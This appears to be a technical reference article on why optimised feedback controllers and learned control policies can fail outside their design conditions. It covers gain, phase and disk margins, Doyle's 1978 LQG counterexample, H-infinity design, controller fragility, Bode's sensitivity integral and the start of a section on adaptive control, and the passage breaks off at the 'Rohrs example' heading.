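# Robustness of optimised controllers and learned policies outside the conditions they were tuned for

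## Feedback controllers, fixed objectives and stability margins

A feedback controller is a rule that repeatedly turns measurements of a system into actions meant to keep the system near some desired behaviour. Examples include thermostats, autopilots and the balancing routines of walking robots. Engineers often find the rule by optimisation, in which a computer scores many candidate rules against a fixed objective and keeps the best one. Robustness is the chosen rule's ability to keep working when real conditions differ from those used in the scoring.

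Control theorists have known since the 1970s that a controller can be optimal for its model and still fail on a system that differs only very slightly from that model. Engineers guard against this with stability margins, which measure how far a system can depart from its model before the controlled system becomes unstable, and with tests in which they disturb the system and observe its recovery. They developed these methods mostly for fairly small controllers of systems that had a mathematical model. Many newer controllers are neural networks trained in very large numbers of simulated trials, and it is not obvious that the same methods can verify them.

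### The feedback loop

Cruise control in a car is an example of feedback control. A sensor measures the speed, and a small computer compares it with the speed the driver has set and opens the throttle if the car is too slow. This changes the speed, which the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats. The car is the plant, the system under control. The rule in the computer is the controller, or the policy if a computer learned it from trials or data. The plant and controller form a closed loop because the output of each is the input of the other.

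The feedback loop doesn't need an exact model of the car. When the car slows on a hill, the controller opens the throttle without measuring the slope. But feedback can also introduce instability. If a correction comes too late or is too strong, the car overshoots the set speed, the next correction overshoots in the other direction, and the swings can grow even if the car is stable without the controller.

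To choose a controller by optimisation, a designer needs an objective and something to evaluate it on. For cruise control the objective might be

J(K) = E[ average over time of (speed error)² + ρ × (throttle movement)² ],

where K is the candidate controller, ρ is a weight that the designer picks, and E is the average over starting speeds, hills and sensor noise. The computer works out each score on one mathematical description of the car, P₀, which engineers call the nominal model. The score of K on some other car P₁ appears nowhere in the formula. Two controllers can therefore tie on P₀ while one of them works on P₁ and the other does not, and averaging over more hills will not separate them, because every hill belongs to the same model car.

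Suppose a car's speed changes at a rate equal to throttle minus speed, in suitable units. This nominal model is written 1/(s+1), where s stands for "rate of change of". The controller sets the throttle to k times the speed error. On this model every positive k is stable, and the error that remains after a change of set speed is a fraction 1/(1+k) of the change. An objective that counts only speed error therefore keeps improving as k rises. If the car also has two lags of 0.025 time units each, such as an engine might have, a driver working the throttle by hand would hardly notice the difference. With the controller connected, however, this second car oscillates with growing swings for every k above about 84, even though the score on the nominal model keeps improving smoothly past that value. A penalty on throttle movement, with weight ρ, would limit k, but the resulting value would depend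 on ρ and not on the lags.

### Four departures from the assumed conditions

The simplest departure is a wrong parameter, where the equations have the right form but one of their numbers is off. For example, the designer may have assumed that a car weighs 1,600 kg when it weighs 2,000 kg with passengers and luggage. Unmodelled dynamics are behaviour that the equations leave out, such as the engine lags above or the computer's delay between reading the speed and moving the throttle. Both are model errors that act inside the feedback loop. The controller responds to the plant's output, so the effect of an error returns to the plant's input and can make a stable loop unstable.

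Disturbances such as hills, gusts, pushes and sensor noise enter the loop from outside without changing the plant. If the loop is stable and linear (doubling every input doubles every output), a bounded disturbance can only produce a bounded error. A stronger gust causes a larger error but cannot make the loop unstable. A controller may therefore recover from every push in tests on the nominal plant and still tolerate almost no additional lag.

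The remaining departure is a state or input that never occurred in design or training. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) observes that a model is a fair approximation only for inputs within some range of size and speed of change, and that outside this range model and system "may behave in grossly different ways". Modellers rarely state the range. On a steep enough hill, the car's throttle is already fully open, so any further demand from the controller changes nothing and the loop is in effect cut. The paper also mentions a design study for the Trident submarine's automatic depth-keeping controller, in which the loop became unstable when one of its two actuators reached its limit. Such a departure acts inside the loop, but only while the system is in the unfamiliar region, often because a disturbance has moved it there. A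 learned policy adds a second problem, because it also produces outputs for states that no trial ever visited, and nothing in training has corrected those outputs.

In practice, model errors, disturbances and unfamiliar states occur together. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe, 2019) gives the example of a drone that learns to fly indoors and later has to carry a payload in the wind with worn components. The payload and the wear are model errors, the wind is a disturbance, and together they may tilt the drone to angles it never reached indoors.

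### Stability, gain margin, phase margin and delay margin

A closed loop is stable if, after a small disturbance, the system settles back to where it should be. In a linear loop, the response is a sum of terms of the form e^(pt), where t is time and the numbers p, called poles, depend on the plant and the controller. The loop is stable exactly when every pole has a negative real part, since each term then dies away. With a nonlinear plant, stability is a local property, because the system may recover from a small disturbance but not from a large one.

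Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, work through a loop that serves well for all the margins. The plant is 1/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10) and the controller multiplies the error by 25, so the whole trip round the loop is

L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10).

The closed-loop poles are −9.33 and −0.33 ± 1.91j, where j is the square root of −1. After a push, the system therefore oscillates with a period of about 3.3 seconds, and the oscillation shrinks to roughly a third of its size every three seconds. The loop is stable, and the margins measure how much would have to change to make it unstable.

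A sine wave sent once round a feedback loop comes back larger or smaller, and late by some fraction of a cycle. The complex number L(jω) describes both changes at frequency ω. Its magnitude is the gain, and its angle is the phase shift. The controller subtracts the measurement from the target, which inverts the wave, so a wave that returns at its original size and exactly half a cycle late sustains itself indefinitely. This happens when L(jω) = −1. A stable loop that changes gradually becomes unstable when L(jω) first equals −1 at some frequency.

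The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop gain can be multiplied before the loop becomes unstable. With a factor g in the loop, the poles are the roots of s³ + 10s² + 10s + (10 + 25g). The course notes *Stability margins* give a test for cubics of this kind that needs no computer. The loop is stable if all the coefficients are positive and the product of the two middle ones exceeds the last. Here this requires 100 > 10 + 25g, or g < 3.6, so the plant could respond 3.6 times as strongly as the model before the loop became unstable. Engineers usually quote such factors in decibels, as 20 log₁₀ g, which gives about 11 dB. Reducing the gain does not make the loop unstable in this example. A plant that falls over when left alone, such as an upright rod, also has a lower limit on the gain, because too weak a correction does not stop the fall.

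The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The wave returns at its original size when ω = 1.78 radians per second. Its lag is then 29.1° short of half a cycle, so the phase margin is 29.1°, or 0.508 radians. The delay margin is the extra delay, in seconds, that the loop can tolerate. A pure delay of τ seconds shifts a wave of frequency ω by ωτ radians, so the delay margin is 0.508/1.78, or about 0.28 seconds. A processor that held each measurement back for longer than that would destabilise the loop. If a loop's gain passes through 1 at several frequencies, the delay margin is the smallest of the delays calculated at those frequencies.

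Designers typically require a gain margin of a factor of two in either direction (±6 dB) and a phase margin of 45°, and aircraft specifications have long included similar figures. The loop above would meet the gain requirement but not the phase requirement. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), an optimal controller that measures the full state of its plant, has large stability margins in its standard form, but its counterpart for noisy, incomplete measurements, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, can have almost none.

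Whether a 45° phase margin is enough depends on how wrong the model is at the critical frequency, where the loop is closest to instability. Seiler and colleagues compare the measured frequency responses of many hard disk drives with the simple model engineers use to design controllers for them. The curves agree at low frequencies, up to 2 or 3 on a rescaled axis, then spread apart in both gain and phase. A slow controller keeps the critical frequency in the range where the model is accurate. If an optimiser makes the controller faster, the critical frequency moves into the range where the model is poor, and the same 45° margin gives less protection.

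### Why single margins can mislead

The gain margin measures how far the gain alone can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin measures the same for phase alone. Real plants deviate in both at once. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop that remains stable for gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1 and has 45° of phase margin, which would pass most reviews. Yet its frequency response L(jω) passes close to −1 at a frequency where neither margin is measured, and a small combined change in gain and phase moves it onto −1, where the loop loses stability. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) reports that some systems with large gain and phase margins can be destabilised by an arbitrarily small combined change.

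An optimiser searching a rich class of controllers may raise the gain margin and the phase margin to meet its requirements, while making the controller less tolerant of simultaneous changes in gain and phase. Hand-designed controllers with a few adjustable terms had too little freedom for this to happen. Once the optimiser has to satisfy the margins, they are part of a fixed objective, and optimising any fixed objective can leave a controller vulnerable to changes that the objective doesn't cover.

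With several loops the effect can be dramatic, and a simplified model of a spinning satellite, which Seiler and colleagues take from earlier work, is simple enough to check by hand. It has two control channels. Let f₁ and f₂ be the factors by which the real gains of the channels differ from the nominal value of 1. The closed-loop poles are then the roots of

s² + (f₁ + f₂)s + f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).

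If only one channel's gain differs from its nominal value, the last product is zero and the loop is stable for every positive gain; the phase margin of each channel is 90°. If one channel is 10 per cent weaker and the other 10 per cent stronger, the constant term becomes 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. A negative constant term means a positive root, so the satellite is unstable. Testing one loop at a time cannot reveal this. Many loops can plausibly change together. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that a change of altitude or airspeed alters the effectiveness of all of an aircraft's control surfaces at once.

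### The disk margin

The disk margin closes this gap for a single loop by allowing gain and phase to vary together. Multiply the loop by a complex number f, whose length changes the gain and whose angle changes the phase, and let f range over the set

f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), for all complex δ with |δ| < α.

For α below 2, this set is a disk in the complex plane that contains the nominal value f = 1. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in the set. This is the symmetric version, in which the gain can rise and fall by the same factor; other versions skew the disk towards gain increases or decreases. The margin equals the reciprocal of the largest value of |S(jω) − ½| over all frequencies, where S(jω) = 1/(1 + L(jω)).

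A disk margin α guarantees minimum gain and phase margins. The loop remains stable when its gain alone is multiplied or divided by any factor up to (2 + α)/(2 − α), or when its phase alone changes by up to 2 arctan(α/2). For α = 2/3, the gain factor is (8/3)/(4/3) = 2, or 6 dB, and the phase change is 2 arctan(1/3), about 37°. The loop's ordinary gain and phase margins may be larger. Some papers use "disk margin" for the gain factor itself, written m_d. A disk margin of 2 in those papers corresponds to α = 2/3 here, and m_d = 1 corresponds to α = 0, which means no margin.

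For the loop 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), the disk margin is α = 0.46, which guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.63 to 1.59 and for phase changes of up to 25.8°. The guaranteed upper gain is well below the true limit of 3.6 because the disk margin also allows for gain and phase changing together. Seiler and colleagues calculate the smallest combined change that destabilises the loop as f = 1.128 − 0.483j. This is 23 per cent more gain with 23° more lag, which is equivalent to a delay of about 0.21 seconds at the frequency where the instability occurs. An engineer who knew only the separate limits, a gain factor of 3.6 and a delay of 0.28 seconds, might well have thought a gain factor of 1.23 and a delay of 0.21 seconds safe together.

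The same idea extends to several channels, with a separate f in each. For the satellite, this gives α = 0.0997, which corresponds to gain factors between 0.905 and 1.105 and reveals the problem that the single-loop margins did not show.

### Learning a policy from trials

Reinforcement learning optimises a policy through repeated trials. The policy is a formula that maps each observation to an action. Its adjustable numbers, θ, may be the four coefficients of a linear rule or the millions of weights in a neural network. In each trial the policy runs on the plant or in a simulator and collects a reward at every step, for instance for each moment that a robot stays upright. After a batch of trials, a learning algorithm adjusts θ to make high total rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to find the θ with the highest expected total reward. Model-free methods do not require equations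 for the plant, but the expectation is still taken over the plants, starting states, disturbances and opponents that occurred in the trials. These training conditions take the place of the nominal model. Designers can widen them by randomising the simulator's physical parameters, which is called domain randomisation, but conditions outside the chosen range still have no influence on the score.

Turchetta and colleagues compared policies trained for reward alone with policies also trained for a stability margin, using a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven horizontal arm has to balance upright. In a simulator, they trained linear policies with four coefficients: five for reward alone, five for reward and delay margin, and five for reward and lower gain margin, which is how far the control action can weaken before the rod falls. They then ran each policy five times on the real pendulum.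 The reward-only policies failed in 80 per cent of runs, though the only change was the move from simulator to hardware. The policies trained with the delay margin failed in 32 per cent of runs, and those trained with the gain margin failed in none. With two grams of added mass, the failure rates were 100, 84 and 0 per cent respectively.

The contrast was milder when they trained one policy of each kind on the hardware itself. Neither failed with five additional grams, but with nine the reward-only policy failed every time and the other never did. The experiment used one small pendulum and very simple policies, and the authors caution that gain and delay margins may not capture robustness in general. Still, it is good evidence that reward in the training conditions is a poor guide to how much model error a policy can tolerate, and that a designer can ask for that tolerance separately.

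### Proof, sample and worst-case search

Turchetta and colleagues had no equations from which to calculate stability margins for the pendulum policies, so they estimated the margins by testing. They multiplied the control action by a trial factor, or delayed the measurements by a trial amount, and counted a setting as stable if the rod and the arm stayed within a few degrees of their targets during the last second of each of five separate five-second runs. A few policies that had looked stable proved unstable in longer simulations. This method needs no model and works on any policy that can be run, but it covers only the conditions tested, and the results are statistically uncertain even for those. For example, if 25 runs were independent, a policy with a true failure rate of 11 per cent would still complete them all without a failure about one time in twenty.

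Calculating a disk margin from a model proves that the modelled loop is stable for every f in the disk, without sampling. Junnarkar and colleagues extend the approach to neural-network controllers. If a certain matrix inequality has a solution, the network stabilises every plant in a stated set around the nominal one, including some whose deviation is nonlinear or varies with time. If the real plant lies outside the set, or the nominal model is badly wrong, the proof does not guarantee stability and the machine may crash. For neural networks, failure to find a solution does not show that the controller is unsafe.

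Suppose a tester draws both of the satellite's channel gains at random, uniformly between 10 per cent too low and 10 per cent too high. The unstable combinations lie in two tiny corners of the square of possible gains, and by the formula above about one draw in 40,000 lands there. A thousand tests would normally all succeed, even though the multi-channel disk margin does not guarantee stability over the full 10 per cent range.

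In a worst-case search, engineers look for the conditions that make a controller fail. For a linear loop, they can calculate the smallest destabilising change directly from the frequency at which |S(jω) − ½| peaks, then insert that change into a detailed nonlinear simulation to see how the failure unfolds. Neural-network policies generally have no such formula, so engineers have to run a second optimisation over pushes, plant parameters or an opponent's moves to find a case where the policy fails. One such case proves that the policy can fail, however many random tests it has passed. If the search finds nothing, the policy may be robust or the search may have been too weak.

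## The 1978 example of an optimal regulator with almost no stability margin

A theorem guarantees large stability margins for every standard LQR design, in which sensors measure the plant's full state. Most real controllers have to estimate part of the state from noisy measurements. The LQG controller is the optimal design for that case, and Doyle (1978) showed that it has no guaranteed margins. The full abstract of his paper, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, is "There are none." He proved the result with a counterexample that has only two state variables and can be worked through by hand.

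### What the linear-quadratic regulator guarantees

An LQR design starts from a linear plant, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x lists the state variables, u is the control input, and A and B are fixed matrices. The design minimises the integral over time of xᵀQx + ρu², where the matrix Q weights state errors and ρ weights control effort. The optimal rule is u = −Kx, and a computer finds the gains K by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation.

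Harvey, Safonov and colleagues (1979), in *Optimal Linear Control*, recall that researchers had promised since about 1960 that such methods would guarantee stability and automate design. Practising engineers mostly kept their older techniques, because their specifications were written in gain and phase margins and it was unclear how to choose Q and ρ to meet them.

Safonov and Athans (1977) did much to close this gap in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*. Despite the "LQG" in the title, their theorem concerns controllers that measure the full state. Such a loop remains stable when its gain is multiplied by any constant factor above 1/2, or when its phase shifts by up to 60° in either direction. This holds for every plant and choice of weights that meets the standard conditions.

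The reason is an identity that Kalman had found earlier, as Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, acknowledge. The course notes *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derive the margins from it. For a single input, Kalman's identity for the loop's frequency response L(jω) has the form

|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + (a term that is never negative).

The left-hand side is the squared distance between L(jω) and the critical point −1, so the curve of L(jω) never enters the circle of radius 1 around −1. A gain factor m destabilises the loop only if mL(jω) reaches −1, that is, if L(jω) reaches −1/m. This cannot happen for any m above 1/2, because −1/m then lies between −2 and 0, inside the circle. The phase margin is at least 60°, because any point on the curve with |L| = 1 lies at distance 1 from the origin and at least 1 from −1, so the angle at the origin between that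 point and −1 is at least that of an equilateral triangle.

The argument requires the controller to measure all the state variables exactly and to act in continuous time. Postlethwaite (2000) pointed out in an email to an engineer that with a sampling computer, the margins only approach these values as the sampling rate rises. The objective must also contain no cross terms (products of state and control), because these can make the added term in Kalman's identity negative.

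The guarantee also depends on the form of the control penalty. *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1983) extended it to nonlinear plants on which the control acts linearly, provided the penalty on control is quadratic. If the designer replaces u² with u⁴, the paper's condition guarantees stability only for gain factors above 3/4, so a steeper penalty on large inputs reduces the guaranteed tolerance of a weak actuator.

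### A plant with two states

The plant in Doyle's example is

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w,
ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w,
y = x₁ + v.

The controller receives only y. The disturbance w and the sensor noise v are white noise with intensities σ and 1, respectively. The objective is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Without control the plant is unstable, and its transfer function from u to y is 1/(s − 1)².

The optimal controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state by running a copy of the plant equations with the same input u, and corrects both of its estimates by d times the difference between the measured y and the predicted one. The regulator then applies u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark the estimates. The Riccati equations give

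f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

A standard result, the separation principle, says that the best filter joined to the best regulator is the best controller overall.

If sensors measured both states, the control law would be u = −f(x₁ + x₂). With a real actuator m times as strong as the model's, the closed-loop poles would be the roots of s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, so the loop would be stable for every m above 2/f. Since f is always above 4, this threshold is below 1/2, which agrees with the LQR guarantee. With q = 1, the threshold is about 0.47.

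With the filter in the loop and the same factor m on the actuator, the poles are the roots of a fourth-order polynomial. All its coefficients must be positive for stability, and only the last two depend on m. They give two necessary conditions:

1 + (1 − m)df > 0, and
d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

The first is an upper limit, m < 1 + 1/(df), and the second is a lower limit, m > 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df).

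For q = σ = 1, f and d are each 4.24 and their product is 17.9, so m must lie between 0.875 and 1.056. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The complete stability test for a fourth-order polynomial raises the lower limit to 0.921 and leaves the upper one unchanged. An actuator 6 per cent stronger than modelled therefore destabilises the loop. The phase margin is 9°, compared with the 60° that full measurement would guarantee.

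For q = σ = 1000, f and d are both 33.7 and their product is 1135. The two conditions then require m to lie between 0.972 and 1.0009, so an actuator just 0.1% stronger than assumed makes the loop unstable. Larger weights shrink the upper margin towards zero. Smaller weights barely help, because df is always at least 16, which keeps the upper limit at or below 1.0625, far short of the usual factor of 2.

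Doyle noted that the margins shrink as the penalty on control effort falls and as the assumed driving noise grows. This surprised practitioners because, as he also noted, the folklore of the time held that both adjustments made a design less sensitive.

### Why the estimator removes the margin

The filter's copy of the plant has an actuator gain of exactly 1. Let e be the error of the estimate. If the real gain is m, the equation for the error is

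ė = (A − dGC)e + (m − 1)Bu + noise,

where C picks out the measured state and G is a column of two ones. At m = 1 the middle term vanishes. The estimation error then dies away at its own rate whatever the controller does, which is why engineers can design the filter and the regulator separately. At any other m, each control action creates a new estimation error, and the regulator responds to that error with more control action. This forms a feedback loop that does not exist in the nominal model. In the stability conditions its strength appears as (m − 1)df, so high gains in the filter and the regulator multiply a small model error.

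The frequency response shows the same weakness. At zero frequency, the loop gain is L(0) = −df/(1 + df), which is −0.947 for q = σ = 1 and −0.9991 for q = σ = 1000, very close to the critical point −1. The disk margin for q = σ = 1 is α = 0.054, about a tenth of a mediocre margin.

The objective does not penalize a small stability margin. It averages over the disturbance w and the sensor noise v but holds m at 1, so it compares a controller that fails at m = 1.001 with one that works up to m = 2 only by their objective values at m = 1.

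### What the example proves

Doyle claimed only to refute a general guarantee, for which one counterexample is enough. He concluded that LQG designers, like users of the older methods, must check the margins of each design. Many LQG designs have good margins, and a designer who calculates them will notice when they are bad.

A three-term controller tuned by a simple rule, 62.5(0.4s + 1)²/[s(0.01s + 1)], stabilises the same plant for every gain factor above 1/3 and has a phase margin of 46°, so the plant itself does not rule out a robust design. Yet this controller's score on the 1978 objective is infinitely bad, because it passes white sensor noise through to the plant input. Real sensor noise has limited bandwidth, so the penalty on a real machine would be finite. Still, an optimiser working on this objective would reject the more robust controller.

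It would be natural to suspect the plant's instability, but Doyle remarked that stable plants can show the same failure, even when they are also minimum phase, which roughly means that they do not first respond in the wrong direction. He printed no example. A mirror image of his plant supplies one:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂ + w,
ẋ₂ = −x₂ + u − w,
y = x₁ + v,

with the objective q(x₂ − x₁)² + u². This plant settles by itself if the controller is switched off. The optimal gains now have sizes f = √(4 + q) − 2 and d = √(4 + σ) − 2, and the upper limit on m is again 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1000 the loop becomes unstable when the actuator is 0.12 per cent too strong. Here the optimal controller itself creates the danger, in a plant that needed no stabilising.

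### Fictitious noise and its price

The first repair, called loop transfer recovery, keeps the LQG method but changes the noise the designer assumes. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise to the filter design, and he and Gunter Stein developed the idea at Honeywell. In Harvey and colleagues' summary, the designer assumes extra noise at the control input, on top of the real process noise, and increases its intensity. The filter then relies less on its model of the plant and more on the measurements. As the intensity grows, the margins approach those of the full-state regulator, at least for minimum-phase plants.

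The fictitious noise makes the estimate less accurate. For the 1978 plant with q = σ = 1, simple formulas give the size of this effect. Let r be the intensity of the fictitious noise added to the second state equation. The cost in the table is the original objective, calculated for the true noise and the nominal plant, divided by its optimal value.

| Fictitious noise r | Stable range of m | Nominal cost relative to optimum |
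|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 to 2.45 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.05 | about 600 |

Even the last row narrowly misses the usual requirement of a factor of two in both directions, and there the filter is so fast that sensor noise dominates the control signal. This plant is an extreme case, and most designs recover their margins with a smaller loss of performance. The table also doesn't show the smallest loss needed for robustness, because fictitious noise only affects the margins indirectly. A designer who wants a particular margin has to raise r, calculate the margin and try again.

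### Putting model error into the objective

H-infinity design, developed in the 1980s, addresses the model error directly. Suppose the real plant is the nominal one multiplied by 1 + Δ, where Δ is a stable but otherwise unknown response whose size at frequency ω is at most W(ω). Engineers choose W to be small at low frequencies, where they know the plant well, and large at high frequencies. The loop is stable for every such Δ if W(ω)|T(jω)| is below 1 at every frequency, where T = L/(1 + L). Harvey and colleagues give the corresponding test for plants with several inputs, which replaces absolute values with singular values, which measure the smallest and largest amplification of a matrix.

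H-infinity optimisation minimises the highest peak of a quantity such as W|T| over all frequencies. An LQG objective instead adds up squared errors over all frequencies, so it gives no special weight to a model error that matters at one frequency. In the 1978 example |T| reaches 17.9 for slow signals, so the loop tolerates a relative error there of only 1/17.9, or 5.6 per cent. An objective that included the peak of W|T| would penalise such a large value of |T|.

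H-infinity calculations resemble those for LQG. Megretski's lecture notes *Algorithms for H-Infinity Optimization* (2004) describe a procedure in which the designer picks a bound on the peak and uses two Riccati equations to test whether any controller achieves it. If one does, explicit formulas give a controller, and the designer can lower the bound and repeat the test.

This improves on LQG because the guarantee now covers a set of plants. But that set is still part of a fixed objective. If W is too small at the frequency where the real plant deviates, the optimal controller may have no protection there. If the designer minimises the wrong peak, the optimiser will worsen properties that the peak does not measure.

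### The dispute over fragile controllers

Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, argued that optimal and robust design methods, including H-infinity, did not account for errors in the controller's own coefficients, which arise from rounding when the controller is built and from component drift. They found that in several published designs, vanishingly small changes to these coefficients made the closed loop unstable. Such controllers usually had very poor gain and phase margins as well.

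Their first example used the plant (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2) and a textbook method for making the upper gain margin large. The controller achieved the intended upper gain margin, a factor of 3.5. But Moreira and Basilio report in *Fragility problem revisited* that it became unstable when the gain fell by 0.08 per cent or the phase shifted by 0.17°.

The journal published Pertti Mäkilä's criticism with Keel and Bhattacharyya's reply as *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). Mäkilä objected that the problem was already well known, came from poorly chosen examples and could easily be cured by changing the optimisation criterion. In *Fragility and robustness*, Paattilammi and Mäkilä (1999) added that how an engineer realises the controller also matters, since the same input–output behaviour can be built from more or less sensitive sets of coefficients.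 In *On the Fragility of High-Dimensional Controllers*, Abdallah and Perez-Gonzalez (2012) traced the problem to the large number of coefficients that optimal controllers tend to have.

Moreira and Basilio recalculated the examples and found that some of the alarming figures were artefacts of the measure. For a magnetic suspension controller, the tolerable change in the coefficients was only about 10⁻¹³ per cent by the 1997 measure. Yet the smallest destabilising change by that measure lowered one coefficient by 80 per cent and barely changed the others. The percentage was tiny because the measure divided the size of the change by the combined size of all the coefficients, the largest of which was about 8 × 10¹⁷. When each coefficient may vary by the same percentage, the controller tolerates 6.58 per cent.

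The first example stayed fragile on the corrected measure, with a tolerance of 0.0377 per cent. A numerical error in the published controller caused part of this fragility, but the corrected version still tolerated only 0.14 per cent. Moreira and Basilio attribute the fragility to the design criterion, which was to raise the upper gain margin. Stability required the frequency response L to encircle −1, and moving the curve away from −1 on one side to raise that margin brought it closer on the other. They then minimised the peak of |S|, where S = 1/(1 + L), which keeps the whole curve away from −1. The resulting first-order controller tolerates gain factors from 0.75 to 1.50 and coefficient changes of 14.2 per cent.

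The critics were right that H-infinity methods do not necessarily produce fragile controllers. However, their remedy was to choose a different objective, which implies that the optimiser had done what the original objective specified. In that respect the 1997 controller repeats the LQG failure, though this time the designers were optimising a stability margin itself.

### Limits that no controller escapes

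A gain range of 0.75 to 1.50 is less than a factor of two either way, partly because of the plant itself. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) explains that any stabilising controller must make S equal to 0 at each unstable pole of the plant and 1 at each zero in the right half-plane, where a zero is a value of s at which the plant's response vanishes. This plant has an unstable pole at 2 and a zero at 1. Because S is a smooth function between these two fixed values, its peak must be at least (2 + 1)/(2 − 1) = 3. Every stabilising controller therefore lets the curve of L come within a distance of 1/3 of −1, and the first-order controller already keeps it almost that far away. A controller designed only for changes in gain could tolerate a wider range, with the largest factor nearly 4 times the smallest, or almost a factor of two either way, but its curve would pass closer to −1.

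Even plants without a zero in the right half-plane are subject to a limit that Hendrik Bode discovered. |S| is the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance on the output, so values below 1 are an improvement and values above 1 are a deterioration. Schuster (2025), in the lecture slides *Multivariable Robust Control*, states the rule for loops with at least two more poles than zeros:

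∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the loop's unstable poles).

For a stable loop the right-hand side is zero, so any improvement in one band of frequencies comes with an equal deterioration elsewhere, measured on this logarithmic scale. If the loop has unstable poles, the deterioration must exceed the improvement. The controller's design determines only the frequencies at which the deterioration occurs.

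For the 1978 plant, which has two unstable poles at 1, Bode's integral is 2π. The LQG controller with q = σ = 1 puts about 40 per cent of this total below a frequency of 1, where |S| reaches 18.9. The hand-tuned controller has the same total, but it spreads the deterioration over frequencies beyond 100 and keeps |S| below 1.3. Bode's integral therefore did not make the tiny margin of 1978 unavoidable, but it does show that the better controller depends on a model that remains accurate over a much wider band.

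Bode's rule applies only to loops with at least two more poles than zeros. An ideal LQR loop has only one more, so it can satisfy the guarantee |1 + L| ≥ 1, which means that |S| never exceeds 1. For the 1978 plant with both states measured, for example, the loop is fs/(s − 1)². A real actuator adds at least one lag, so the rule then applies and |S| must exceed 1 at some frequency. Consistent with this, Harvey and colleagues found that making the loop attenuate high frequencies faster reduces the margins.

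In *Respect the Unstable*, the published text of his 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) derived a practical limit from the integral. He called the conserved quantity "dirt", which a designer can move from one frequency to another but never remove. Every piece of hardware has an available bandwidth Ω, beyond which its response is too uncertain to shape, so all the dirt has to fit below Ω and can't be spread thinly over an infinite range, as it could in theory. For a plant with one unstable pole p, the lowest constant value of |S| that satisfies the integral is e^(πp/Ω).

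Balancing a stick on a hand illustrates the formula. A stick of length ℓ with its mass at the tip has an unstable pole at √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12.5 radians per second, the smallest possible peak |S| is about 2.2 for a stick one metre long and 4.2 for one of 30 centimetres. With the short stick, the loop must come within a distance of 0.24 of instability, so small errors in the person's movements are enough to make it fall.

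The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, had the same problem on a larger scale. Its fastest unstable pole was at 6 radians per second, equivalent to balancing a stick about 30 centimetres long. The bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Stein calculated from the integral that |S| would have to peak at about 1.75 or higher if the controller was also to perform adequately at low frequencies. A realistic loop of this shape had a phase margin of 35°, short of the 45° in the military specification. Several teams had used modern optimisation tools on the aircraft and discovered the conflict only late in the design. None found a controller that met the specification, and the aircraft flew with an exemption. Stein recommends an available bandwidth at least ten times the unstable pole.

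These limits assume an actuator that can deliver whatever the controller commands. Skogestad, Havre and Larsson (2002), in *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants*, show that noise and disturbances in an unstable plant lead to a minimum control effort that no controller can avoid. If that effort exceeds the actuator's range, stabilisation may be impossible. Suppose the magnitude of u in the 1978 plant cannot exceed 1. Once a disturbance has pushed x₂ above 1, its rate of change, x₂ + u, stays positive even at full opposite control, so x₂ keeps growing under any controller, including those with ample gain and phase margins.

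## Adaptive controllers: the Rohrs example and the X-15 accident of 1967

The controllers in the previous examples keep their gains fixed while running. A single set of gains may not suit a plant that changes greatly in use, such as an aircraft that flies both through dense air and at the edge of space. An adaptive controller therefore adjusts its gains during operation, continuing to optimise a fixed objective using measurements from the real plant. Errors in the nominal model can still do harm. Around 1980, control theorists found that the adjustment could destabilise loops that would have been stable with constant gains. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) cites examples of such instability from as early as 1979.

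### Adjusting gains to match a reference model

In model-reference adaptive control, the designer describes the desired behaviour with a reference model, a small simulation that runs alongside the plant and receives the same command r. The difference between the plant's output y and the model's output y_m is the tracking error, e = y − y_m. A simple case is

plant: ẏ = −y + 2u,
reference model: ẏ_m = −3y_m + 3r,
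controller: u = k_r r + k_y y.

With k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1, the plant would copy the model exactly. The designer doesn't know the plant's numbers, so the controller starts from a guess and changes its gains continuously at the rates

k̇_r = −γre and k̇_y = −γye,

where γ is the adaptation rate. If the output is positive and too large, for example, k_y falls and the feedback pushes the output down harder. The rule is roughly gradient descent on the squared tracking error.

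A short calculation proves that this works on the nominal plant. Let

V = e²/2 + (k_r − 1.5)²/γ + (k_y + 1)²/γ.

Substituting the equations above gives V̇ = −3e², so V never increases. The gains therefore stay bounded and the tracking error goes to zero for any starting guess and any bounded command. The proof does not show that the gains reach 1.5 and −1. It assumes that the plant has exactly the form the designer wrote down and that no disturbances act on it.

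### The Rohrs example

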